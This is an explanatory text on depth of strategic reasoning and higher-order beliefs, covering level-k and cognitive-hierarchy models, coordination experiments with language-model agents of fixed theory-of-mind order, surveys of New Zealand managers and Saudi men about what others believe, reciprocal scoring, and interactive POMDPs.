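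| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 16.2 | Level 3 | 2.8 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 12.7 | Level 3 | 3.7 |

The same player should guess about 25 among the chief executives and about 13 among the game theorists, although the rules are identical. Some samples are small. The one for chief executives had only 20 people, and the 90% confidence interval for their τ runs from 0.3 to 1.8.

Higher stakes may also lead people to reason more deeply. In a variant whose equilibrium was 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimated number of reasoning steps.

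A player can also misjudge a group by seeing an unrepresentative part of it. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) models people who mostly see others of similar depth, as on a leaderboard that shows only nearby competitors. A *k*-step thinker gives *h*-step thinkers a weight proportional to *p*^(*k* − *h*)*f*(*h*). When *p* is 1, the model is the cognitive hierarchy. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes level-k reasoning, because only the people one step below remain visible.

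Suppose τ is 1.5 and *p* is 0.5. Everyone then plays as if the average depth were 3. The average guess is 32.3, and the target is 21.6. Three-step thinkers guess 20.6, which is very close, but the deepest thinkers guess about 16. They lose because they overestimate how deeply the others reason, and being good at reasoning doesn't correct that.

### Cleaner measures of depth

A player who guesses 22 may have taken two steps of reasoning, but may also have liked the number or started somewhere other than 50. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game with fewer such ambiguities.

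Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The natural starting point is 20, the largest sure amount. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on, so each request corresponds to a number of steps of reasoning. No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. In the only symmetric equilibrium, players choose at random with the probabilities below.

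The table shows what 108 economics students in Tel Aviv asked for. None of them had studied game theory. The last column gives the average payoff each request would have earned against this group.

| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium share | Actual share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
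| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

About three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Most of them explained their choice as a chain of best responses. Students who asked for less than 17 often said they had guessed, and only one described four steps of reasoning.

Three steps was the best depth against this group, but a small change in the rules made two steps best. In a second version, a player who asked for 20 also won the bonus if the other asked for 11. This made 20 more attractive, and 47% of the 72 participants asked for 19. Against them, the best request was 18, worth 27.4 on average. A player who kept using the best depth from the first version would have reasoned one step too far, asked for 17, and received only 21.4 on average.

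Arad and Rubinstein tested whether people stop at three steps because each step costs another sure shekel. In a third version of the game, every number below 20 guaranteed the same amount, yet participants still rarely went beyond three steps. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found very limited depth of reasoning, and saw little learning when people played repeatedly. However, the level-k model predicts behaviour badly in some other games with a very similar structure.

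#### Ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured depth of reasoning without assuming any particular starting point. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. Player 4 has a dominant action. Player 3 can work out their own best choice by trusting player 4 to take that action. Player 2 has to trust player 3 to reason this way, and player 1 needs one more step.

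The games come in two versions that differ only in player 4's payoffs, so that player 4 has a different dominant action in each. Each participant plays all four positions in both versions, for a total of eight games. A participant who understands only their own payoffs will change their choice as player 4 but has no reason to change it as player 3. One who also expects others to be rational will change it in both positions. Kneeland's main assumption is that people don't respond to payoffs beyond their depth of reasoning.

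Of her participants, 93% were rational, meaning that they responded correctly to their own payoffs, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also believed that others believed this, and 22% went at least one order further. So 7% did not respond correctly to their own payoffs, 22% did but went no further, 27% stopped at believing that others were rational, and 22% stopped at believing that others believed this.

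These participants seem to reason further than Nagel's did, but the two results are compatible. Someone who can reason four steps, but expects others to reason only one, should guess like a two-step thinker. Guesses therefore reflect both ability and beliefs about other people. Arad and Rubinstein thought their participants stopped at three steps because they didn't expect others to take more than two. They also suggested that this may stem from language, since most people can't follow a sentence with so many nested thoughts.

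Most researchers have attributed bounded reasoning to limited ability. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) proposes a way to test that explanation without separate measures of intelligence or sophistication, which may capture something other than ability. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice of game can change a person's measured order of rationality, perhaps enough to invalidate the measurement. An agent that knows how deeply its partner reasoned in one game should probably be cautious about assuming the same depth in another.

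### When the wrong depths meet

An extra step of reasoning moves a player's guess by a few points in the guessing game, but it can reverse the choice in a game that rewards agents for choosing differently.

Camerer and his co-authors discuss a market with room for only some of the firms that might enter. Entering pays 1 if there is room and 0 otherwise, while staying out pays 0.5. Suppose there is room for 30% of the firms. Level-0 firms enter half the time, which is too often, so a level-1 firm stays out. A level-2 firm expects the others to stay out, so it enters. A level-3 firm expects the others to enter, so it stays out, and so on.

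In the cognitive hierarchy model, differences in reasoning depth can help firms coordinate. With τ at 1.5, a two-step thinker expects 40% of the others to be level-0 firms, half of which enter. It therefore expects only 20% of the others to enter a market with room for 30%, so it enters and fills some of the remaining space. This may explain why entry in experiments rises steadily with the size of the market, even when players can't communicate and have no chance to learn. Players still enter small markets too often and large ones too rarely.

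With only two agents, differences in reasoning depth can't average out across a crowd. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language-model agents in a game where both choose A or B at the same time, without communicating. Each agent gets 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. A game lasts 15 rounds, so the maximum score is 75.

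The researchers fixed each agent's order of theory of mind. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 partner would do and responds to that prediction, and an order-2 agent does the same for an order-1 partner. All the agents used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, and each pairing played 30 times. Since the researchers built these steps into the agents, the results don't show how deeply the model would reason unaided.

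Every game began with the agents already choosing the same option. Suppose that both have just chosen A, and that each remembers only the last round:

- **Order 0** expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B.
- **Order 1** expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- **Order 2** expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

An order-1 agent therefore does the opposite of an order-0 or order-2 partner. Once the two have chosen differently, neither has a reason to change, so they score in every round. Two order-1 agents both stay, and two agents that are each order-0 or order-2 both switch every time, so these pairs never score.

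Mu and colleagues also tested agents that remember how often their partner has chosen each option, and agents in three more complicated tasks. In two of these, the agents had to get past each other on a grid to reach their goals. The second grid was narrower, so one agent had to step away from its goal to let the other through. In the third task, based on the video game *Overcooked*, they had to cook and deliver onion soup in a small symmetrical kitchen. The first two columns of results show points. The others show how many steps a pair needed, so lower is better. Ranges cover both ways of assigning the two roles.

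| Orders of the pair | Remembers last round (max. 75) | Remembers counts (max. 75) | First grid (limit 30) | Narrow grid (limit 30) | *Overcooked* (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30 | 83.5 |
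| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16.0–22.0 | 28.2–30 | 29.9–30 | 95.0–99.1 |

Pairs one order apart did well in every task, while the other pairs mostly ran out of time. Two agents choosing at random would have averaged 37.5 points in the A-or-B game, more than the badly matched pairs scored by reasoning about their partners. Raising both agents from order 0 to order 1 didn't help, because they still made the same moves at the same time.

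### An agent that estimates its partner's depth

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its partner. It keeps three models of the partner, one for each order, and each model predicts the partner's next action. The agent acts on one of these predictions, sees what the partner does, and lowers the score of each model that was wrong.

They tried two ways of choosing a model. *Follow-the-leader* always uses the one with the fewest past mistakes. *Hedge* gives each model a weight, starting at 1, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Each time a model predicts wrongly, Hedge multiplies that model's weight by *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37.

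The table shows three rounds of Hedge with an order-1 partner. Both agents have just chosen A, and in the first round the agent happens to pick the order-0 model.

| Round | Model used | Prediction | Agent's choice | Partner's choice | Weights afterwards (orders 0, 1, 2) | Chance of picking each model next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 0 | B | A | A | 0.37, 1, 0.37 | 21%, 58%, 21% |
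| 2 | Order 1 | A | B | A | 0.14, 1, 0.14 | 11%, 79%, 11% |
| 3 | Order 1 | A | B | A | 0.14, 1, 0.14 | 11%, 79%, 11% |

In the first two rounds, the order-0 and order-2 models wrongly predict that the partner will switch. By the third round the agents are coordinating, and all three models predict that the partner will not switch. The weights stop changing because the partner's behaviour no longer distinguishes the models. The agent is still unsure of its partner's order, but this doesn't matter as long as they keep coordinating.

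We can use the same rule to calculate how many points agents lose because of the uncertainty. An agent using Hedge should average 69.9 points with an order-1 partner and 73.1 with an order-0 or order-2 partner. In the version with one round of memory, the measured averages were 70.0 with an order-1 partner and between 72.8 and 73.3 with the others, so this account of the agents' behavior seems right.

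Follow-the-leader did slightly better with order-0 and order-2 partners, scoring the full 75, and also got 70 with an order-1 partner. But two follow-the-leader agents playing each other scored 0. They start with the same record and break ties the same way, so each expects the other to switch, and both stay. Then each expects the other to stay, so both switch, and the cycle repeats. Two Hedge agents averaged 68.2, since their random choices soon differ.

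The adaptive agent can learn about its partner only when its models predict different actions. In one *Overcooked* game, it learned nothing in the first four steps because the two agents didn't get in each other's way. At the fifth step, both headed for the pot. An order-0 partner would walk into the contested space, while an order-1 partner would wait, so the agent updated its weights based on what its partner did.

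Mu and colleagues also compared several agents in *Overcooked* across a range of partners, including two that don't use language models. The adaptive agents needed 48.1 and 49.2 steps on average, compared with 56.0 for the best fixed-order agent. But an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a population of partners needed 49.1, so modelling the partner's order gave no clear advantage over this approach in this task.

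### How far the finding reaches

These results come from games in which agents must choose different options. Suppose instead that two agents get a reward for choosing the same option, and that both expect a level-0 agent to choose A. A level-1 agent then chooses A, a level-2 agent expects this and also chooses A, and so does every deeper agent, so the two agents coordinate whatever their depths.

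In the joining example, if a level-0 agent joins half the time, joining is worth 5 to a level-1 agent, so it stays out and takes the certain 6. Every deeper agent stays out as well. If staying out were worth only 4, all of them would join. Camerer and his co-authors find the same pattern in two-player games of this type. When three players all have to join, a level-1 agent expects both of the others to join only a quarter of the time, so staying out would have to be worth less than 2.5 for it to join. The outcome in these examples depends on the assumption about level 0 and is the same whatever the agents' depths.

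Agents can need compatible depths of reasoning even when they want the same thing. Suppose two agents want to match, but one has just chosen A and the other B. An order-0 agent expects its partner to choose the same option again, so two order-0 agents will both switch and miss each other again. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so two order-1 agents will both stay where they are and also miss. An order-0 and an order-1 agent will match, because only the order-0 agent switches.

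How much depth matters depends partly on *r*, the weight on others' actions. In the matching game with a commonly known estimate *m*, if level-0 agents choose *m* + *d*, a level-k agent chooses *m* + *r*ᵏ*d*. The guessing game has the same form, with *m* at 0, *d* at 50 and *r* at two-thirds. When *r* is between 0 and 1, the choices at all levels lie on the same side of *m* and get closer together as depth increases. When *r* is negative, they alternate between the two sides. In the A-or-B game, the best reply is always the opposite of the other agent's choice, which corresponds to an *r* of −1, so the choices alternate without getting closer.

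This also suggests that agents in the A-or-B game should coordinate whenever their orders differ by an odd number, not only when they differ by one. An order-3 agent would stay, as an order-1 agent does, and so should coordinate with an order-0 partner. Mu and colleagues didn't test this, because they stopped at order 2. They chose that limit because higher orders are mentally demanding and studies suggest that people rarely go beyond the second.

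To test what weakens the effect, they added a third option, so that two of the three were good replies to any choice, and raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, from 0.1 to 0.9. With one round of memory, the pairs that had scored 0 now averaged between 40.5 and 66.0, and pairs one order apart averaged between 46.5 and 74.0. Random choice would score 50 in this version, so one of the supposedly well-matched pairings, order 1 with order 2, did slightly worse than chance.

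Mu and colleagues conclude that compatible depths matter most when the task has few good replies and the agents respond to them reliably. This is plausible, but they changed the number of options and the temperature together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Their tasks also gave both agents the same reward, whereas in a competitive game a deeper agent may be able to exploit a shallower one.

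## How wrong people and firms are about what others believe

Laboratory games show how people forecast strangers under unfamiliar rules. A manager who sets prices, or a husband who worries about what his neighbours think, has had years to learn about the people around him and might forecast them more accurately.

To measure how well people know what others believe, researchers ask each person a question, such as what inflation will be over the next year, and then ask them to forecast the others' average answer. They compare this second-order forecast with the actual average, which is available as soon as the survey ends. Researchers can therefore score the forecast even when the outcome is years away, or when the question asks for an opinion and has no correct answer.

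Paying respondents for accurate answers, which should discourage careless guesses, doesn't seem to make much difference. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured people's perceptions of others outside the laboratory, and found no systematic relation between payment and the share of people who were wrong. Studies that paid may have asked harder questions, so the comparison can't rule out an effect on a particular question. But the result is what we would expect if people try to answer correctly and lack the information.

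### Managers in New Zealand

The most detailed evidence on firms comes from *Do You Know That I Know That You Know…?*, for which Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed 1,032 managers in New Zealand in late 2017 and early 2018. Each manager assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation over the next 12 months, then did the same for what other managers across the economy expected.

| | Own forecast | Forecast attributed to others |
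|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Spread across managers (standard deviation) | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Average uncertainty of a single manager (standard deviation) | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |

Managers' average inflation expectation was almost identical to their average estimate of what other managers expected. They expected more inflation than there was at the time, but as a group they were right about one another. Only 2% gave the same figure for both, so they weren't simply repeating their own answers.

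Individual managers did much worse. The correct answer to the second question was the same for everyone, about 3.4%, so the 2.4-point spread in the second column is all error. A typical manager was wrong about the others by more than two percentage points, in a country where inflation was only a few per cent. Most of these errors cancelled out, and in the matching game only the shared part of an error feeds back on itself.

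The near-perfect average may also have been partly luck. When half of the managers answered again three months later, their own forecasts averaged 3.0% and the forecasts they attributed to others averaged 3.5%, a statistically significant gap. Between the two surveys, most of them had received information about inflation or about other managers.

#### What the spread shows

Managers agreed more about what inflation others expected than about inflation itself, and each was also more certain about others' expectations, even though other people's minds are harder to observe than prices. The model with a public and a private signal predicts this, because forecasts of others' beliefs rely more on the public signal. In that model, the spread and uncertainty of these forecasts should equal those of managers' own inflation forecasts multiplied by the weight each manager puts on the private signal.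 In the survey, both were about 0.8 times as large as for inflation, which implies that private signals were about four times as precise as public ones.

Coibion and colleagues also estimated *r*, the weight on others' actions. They asked managers to suppose that the general price level had risen by 10% and say how much their competitors would raise prices, how much their own firm would, and how much their own firm would if competitors didn't raise theirs. The answers imply an *r* of about 0.7. At that weight, if all firms overpredicted the average price by one point, prices would be 2.3 points too high under the formula for shared errors.

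The model also makes two other predictions that fail. It predicts a perfect correlation between managers' own forecasts and those they attribute to others, but the correlation was 0.68. It also predicts that managers' uncertainty should match their disagreement, but their uncertainty was only about a third as large. Random reporting errors seem too small to explain this, because managers who answered the same question twice gave nearly the same answer. Differences in depth of reasoning didn't explain much either. Coibion and his co-authors think a more promising explanation is that managers start with different views of normal inflation and are unsure what others consider normal, but they cannot tell from their data whether this would fit fully.

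#### What changed managers' minds

After these questions, the researchers gave randomly chosen groups of managers different information and asked again. The table shows how strongly the new answers depended on the old ones. A lower number means managers relied less on their earlier belief.

| Information received | Own forecast | Forecast attributed to others | Own forecast three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
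| None | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Managers' average own forecast | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Average forecast that managers attribute to others | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Both averages | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Latest inflation rate | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The number in the first row is below 1 mainly because the second round of questions asked for a single figure instead of probabilities.

Surprisingly, the third row shows that managers who learned what others *thought others expected* almost abandoned their earlier beliefs, while those who learned what others expected kept much of theirs. The two figures were nearly the same, 3.5% and 3.3%. The signal model predicts the reverse unless managers considered the first figure about ten times as precise as the second, and it is hard to see why they would. The model with different views of normal inflation can produce the pattern, but partly as a statistical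 artefact of how the researchers measured reliance on old beliefs. Nobody seems to have a convincing explanation yet.

#### Did firms act differently?

Managers stated their plans for the next three months before receiving any information, so the researchers could later compare plans with outcomes. They estimate that raising a manager's expected inflation by one percentage point increased employment by about 0.4 points and fixed assets by about 0.2 points relative to plan, but had little or no effect on prices and wages.

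The investment result holds for every kind of information, but the employment result does not. Among managers who received both averages, the estimated effect on employment was negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The working paper by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2018) described the same response whichever information managers received, but the figures in the later version support this only for investment. The lack of a price response also fits poorly with theories in which higher-order beliefs matter because firms want to match one another's prices.

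The survey also doesn't show whether firms acted on their own inflation forecasts or on their forecasts of what other managers expected, because each piece of information changed both. Researchers could try to separate the two only in the group that received both averages, and there the two forecasts moved so closely together that the estimates were inconclusive.

### What Saudi men thought other men thought

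The managers' errors mostly cancelled out, but most people in Saudi Arabia were wrong in the same direction about an opinion that affected whether women worked.

For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

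Errors were even more common in a national online survey of about 1,500 men, who were guessing about strangers rather than neighbours. In that survey, 82% agreed, and 92% underestimated the share who did.

The guesses could have been right if the men had claimed to be more liberal than they were. To check, the researchers had half of the national sample answer through a list. These respondents saw several policy positions and said only how many they supported. Some lists included women's right to work and others left it out, so the difference in the average count estimates the share who support it. The estimate was 80%, close to the figure from the direct question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicates the underestimation among male and female students in Riyadh, but finds markedly different patterns for questions about how a woman's job affects her family, so people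 can evidently misjudge one part of an issue without misjudging all of it.

#### Correcting the error

Half of the men in the Riyadh sessions, chosen at random, then saw how the others in their session had answered. All the men chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who saw no answers, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who saw them. All of the increase came from men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%.

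Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again and reached about three-quarters of them. Among men who had seen the correct numbers, 16% said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment, compared with 6% in the uncorrected group. The figures for job interviews were 6% and 1%. Men who had seen the correct numbers also still gave higher estimates of how many neighbours supported women working. More of their wives had jobs outside the home, but the difference was too small to confirm with a sample of this size.

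The job search figures come from the husbands, who may have wanted to please the researchers. A separate experiment avoids this problem. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either from home or, for 20% more pay, interviewing people in shopping malls. It told a random subset of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. About 33% of the women who heard this figure chose the mall, compared with 18% of the others, and the company's records show that more of the women who heard it turned up to do the work.

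The correction worked even though each man received it privately. A man who fears disapproval mainly needs to know what his neighbours think. The same kind of correction wouldn't have helped in the joining example, where A was already right about B's opinion of the project and wrong only about B's forecast.

Some men may also have changed their own opinion after seeing how many others disagreed with them. Bursztyn and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't ask for opinions again. But persuasion can't explain the effect among men who had supported women's work from the start, which was just as large.

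### How common such errors are

A similar gap exists on climate change. For *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which contain 92% of the world's population according to the University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey*. Of those interviewed, 69% said they were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. When asked how many people in their own country would say the same, they guessed 43% on average, and people guessed too low in every country, according to Our World in Data. If people contribute only when they expect others to, this pessimism could prevent contributions that most of them would be willing to make.

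The 69% may overstate how many people would contribute, because saying yes to an interviewer doesn't oblige anyone to pay. If many people would not pay, then 43% is a poor forecast of what others say but may be a reasonable forecast of what they would do, which is what matters to a person deciding whether to contribute.

Bursztyn and Yang found errors in most areas that researchers have studied. The 81 papers they reviewed contain 434 measured perceptions, though many of these are guesses about facts about other people, such as the number of immigrants, and not second-order forecasts. They counted an answer as correct if it was within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this generous standard, a majority of respondents was right in only a fifth of cases.

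The errors also tended to go in one direction. In about 80% of cases, the people on one side of the truth outnumbered those on the other by at least 1.5 to 1, and in almost half of cases by more than 2.5 to 1. Such errors don't cancel out, so they can do more damage than the wide but balanced errors of the New Zealand managers. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that even slight misperceptions can greatly harm what a population eventually learns.

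People were more accurate about members of their own group than about outsiders. Most of the evidence comes from American Democrats and Republicans guessing one another's opinions.

These figures probably overstate how often people are wrong. Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge that studies are more likely to be published if they find mistakes, although they included any paper that measured perceptions of others, whether or not it was looking for them. They also report that telling people the truth generally corrects their beliefs. But large changes in behaviour often appear only in studies that measure behaviour immediately afterwards, so the later job applications in Riyadh are unusual.

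### Why people get it wrong

One proposed cause is *projection*, in which people assume that others think as they do. Bursztyn and Yang found a strong positive relation between people's own attitudes and those they attribute to others. The New Zealand managers showed the same pattern for inflation and in a round of the guessing game. The aim of the game was to choose two-thirds of the average number, but most managers expected other managers to choose a number in the same range as their own, according to the 2018 working paper.

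A person's own view is evidence about others' views if they have all seen similar things, so a sensible forecaster should give it some weight. A positive relation between people's own views and their forecasts of others' views therefore doesn't prove a mistake. Projection is an error only when the weight is too high, as it was in some of Cornand and Heinemann's sessions.

Projection also cannot be the main cause of the Saudi error. Most of the men supported women working, so they would have guessed too high if they had assumed that others agreed with them. The same reasoning applies to climate action. Projection may still explain why the minority of Saudi men who opposed women working underestimated support by about 1.6 times as much as the rest.

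A better explanation for these cases is that people read silence as agreement. A man who supports women working but fears disapproval says nothing and keeps his wife at home. His neighbours conclude that he accepts the custom, and he concludes the same about them. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately reject a view that they wrongly think most others hold. It can persist because people avoid the behaviour that would reveal what they really think.

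In another national survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. These men made very large errors, while men who discussed it often made very small ones. This fits the explanation well but isn't conclusive, since men with openly supportive friends may find the subject easier to raise.

People may also *see an unrepresentative sample* of others' views. They hear most from friends, the most outspoken people and those the media choose to feature, and may treat their views as typical. Bursztyn and Yang suggest that slanted media could make people's errors about political opponents fall mostly in one direction.

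#### Telling the causes apart

Bursztyn and Yang point out that most existing studies can't tell these causes apart. A successful correction doesn't reveal the cause, because giving people the true figure would remove the error whatever had caused it. To separate the causes, an experiment would have to vary one at a time and leave other people's real opinions unchanged.

| Suspected cause | What to vary at random | Sign of the error |
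|---|---|---|
| Projection | A private hint that changes the participant's own view | The forecast of others moves further than the hint justifies |
| Reading silence as agreement | Whether people who said nothing had a chance to speak, or were afraid to | The forecast stays the same when participants learn that silence means nothing |
| Unrepresentative sample | Whether participants see randomly chosen opinions or a selected set, with the selection explained | The forecast follows the selected set as if it were random |

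Some response to each change is reasonable, so each test requires calculating what a careful person would conclude. Cornand and Heinemann's hints meet the requirements of the first row, so their result is good evidence of projection. The other two tests are harder to run on a real norm, where participants arrive with years of experience that the researcher can't vary.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

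All these studies compare people's forecasts of others' beliefs with what those others actually believe. *Reciprocal scoring* instead pays forecasters according to how well they predict other forecasters' answers, typically the median answer of a separate group. It can therefore reward effort on questions that nobody can score in time, such as the chance of a disaster within a century or the effect of a policy that no government has tried.

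The method relies on the argument that if a forecaster thinks the other group is careful and has seen the same evidence, her best guess of its median is her best estimate of the truth. She therefore gains by working out that estimate and reporting it.

The argument fails if she knows something the others don't. Suppose the evidence everyone has seen points to a 20% chance of some event, but her private information lowers it to 5%. She expects the others to say 20%, so she earns most by saying 20% too and withholding the information that would have been most useful.

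Reciprocal scoring is a matching game with *r* equal to 1, because the truth doesn't affect anyone's payment. In the earlier case with a true value of 100 and a public signal of 110, honest estimates average 105, but forecasters who keep predicting one another's forecasts all end up at 110. They all earn full marks because they agree, but their error is twice that of the honest average.

Real forecasters would probably stop earlier. Cornand and Heinemann's participants gave the public hint a weight of about 0.8 when they were paid only for matching each other. That weight would put the average here at about 108, which is still worse than 105.

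Keeping the two groups apart stops them from agreeing on an answer in advance, but they can still converge by relying on the same public information. A better safeguard is to mix in questions whose answers will soon be known, pay forecasters for accuracy on those, and not tell them which they are. Forecasters then have some reason to be accurate on every question. Organisers can also ask each forecaster for her own estimate and her prediction of the others' estimates. A large gap between the two suggests that she either has private information or misjudges the group, which gives the organisers a reason to ask her about it.

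How much accuracy is lost by asking people what others believe, instead of what they believe themselves, depends on whether they make the same errors about one another. Among the New Zealand managers, replacing their own forecasts with those they attributed to others would have changed the average by only 0.1 points in the first survey, and both averages were too high. In Riyadh, 87% of the men supported women working, but an organiser relying on their predictions of one another would have concluded that far fewer did.

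## Algorithms that track another agent's beliefs

The managers in New Zealand and the husbands in Riyadh made one-off forecasts of what others believed. An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can revise its forecast, because each of the partner's actions is a clue to what the partner believes. Computer scientists have written algorithms that use these clues systematically, and have found limits to what any such algorithm can learn.

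### Putting the other agent into the state

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes one agent in a world it cannot fully see. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

A POMDP treats other agents as noise. If a rival sometimes moves an object, the agent assumes that the object sometimes moves by itself, with fixed probabilities, and it can't learn that the rival has changed its mind. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore put the other agent into the state. In their *interactive POMDP*, the agent has beliefs about *interactive states*, which combine a state of the world with a model of the other agent:

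*IS* = *S* × *M*

Here *S* is the set of states of the world and *M* is the set of models. A model gives probabilities for the other agent's next action, based on what that agent has seen so far. It can be as simple as a fixed frequency for each action, or it can be one of Harsanyi's types, which has its own beliefs, preferences and senses and chooses the best action it can. A type's beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent, so one model can contain another.

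No program can handle endless nesting exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else as noise, though it still plans sensibly, unlike the level-0 player in the guessing game. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent's models of the other agent go up to level 1, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that an agent can't see another's beliefs and can change them only through actions the other can observe.

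### One update with two models

Suppose A is thinking of joining a project next week. As in the earlier example, joining pays A 10 if the project is good and B puts money in too, and nothing otherwise, while staying out pays 6. The project is equally likely to be good or bad. A has two level-0 models of B, which it considers equally likely:

- **Cautious** B puts money in only if it gives the project at least a 0.7 chance of being good.
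- **Bold** B needs only 0.4.

In both models, B initially gives the project a 0.5 chance. Every week B decides whether to put money in, and then gets a private report on the project that is right 80% of the time. A gets its own, equally reliable report and hears a rumour, right 90% of the time, about what B did.

This week, A's report is favourable and the rumour is that B held back. A updates its beliefs in four steps.

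1. **Predict B's action from each model.** At 0.5, Cautious B holds back and Bold B puts money in.
2. **Predict what B observes.** B's report is favourable with probability 0.8 if the project is good and 0.2 if it is bad.
3. **Update B's belief inside each model.** A favourable report raises B's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.2. Each model therefore splits in two.
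4. **Reweight the models.** A multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance that it would have produced A's own report and the rumour, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Model of B | B's new belief | Good, before step 4 | Bad, before step 4 | Good, after | Bad, after | Puts money in next week? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.8 | 20% | 5% | 57.6% | 3.6% | Yes |
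| Cautious | 0.2 | 5% | 20% | 14.4% | 14.4% | No |
| Bold | 0.8 | 20% | 5% | 6.4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Bold | 0.2 | 5% | 20% | 1.6% | 1.6% | No |

A is now 90% sure that B is cautious. It also gives B a 68% chance of putting money in next week, although B probably held back this week. An observer who went only by B's record would have expected B to hold back next week too.

The probability that the project is good and B puts money in is 64%, so joining is worth 6.4 and A should join. If A had kept separate estimates of the project and of B, it would have multiplied 80% by 68%, got 54%, and stayed out. That figure is too low because B's report depends on the same project as A's, which makes B more likely to put money in when the project is good. An interactive POMDP captures this because it assigns probabilities to combinations of the project's quality and B's beliefs.

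After the update, A can forget the reports and rumours. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that the current probabilities contain everything in the agent's history that is useful for its decisions.

#### How much tracking is worth

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested their method on a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. An agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 point to listen for growls, which indicate the correct door 85% of the time. A second agent plays at the same time, and whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door. A creak suggests that the other agent has just opened a door.

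They compared a level-1 agent with an agent that treated the other player as noise and always gave it a 10% chance of opening each door. At one point in a three-step game, the level-1 agent put these chances at 0.9% and 2.5%. This meant the tiger had probably not moved, so the agent could rely more on the growls it had already heard. If it heard a creak, it knew that the earlier growls were probably worthless. Tracking the other agent made no difference in a one-step game and helped more in the three-step game than in the two-step one.

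### Why the calculation grows

The number of models grows over time because each model splits into one for every observation the other agent might make. In the project example, two models become four after a week and 2,048 after ten weeks. Many of these are duplicates because B's belief depends only on how many reports were favourable, not on their order. Merging the duplicates leaves 22 models. When the order matters, as it does if the world changes between observations, there may be few duplicates to merge.

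The number of models also grows with depth. If an agent considers *M* models at each level, a level-*l* agent has to solve roughly *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models at each level, a level-1 agent solves about 10 POMDPs and a level-3 agent about 1,000. Even a single POMDP can take impractically long to solve when the agent plans many steps ahead, and no program can solve every POMDP with an unlimited horizon.

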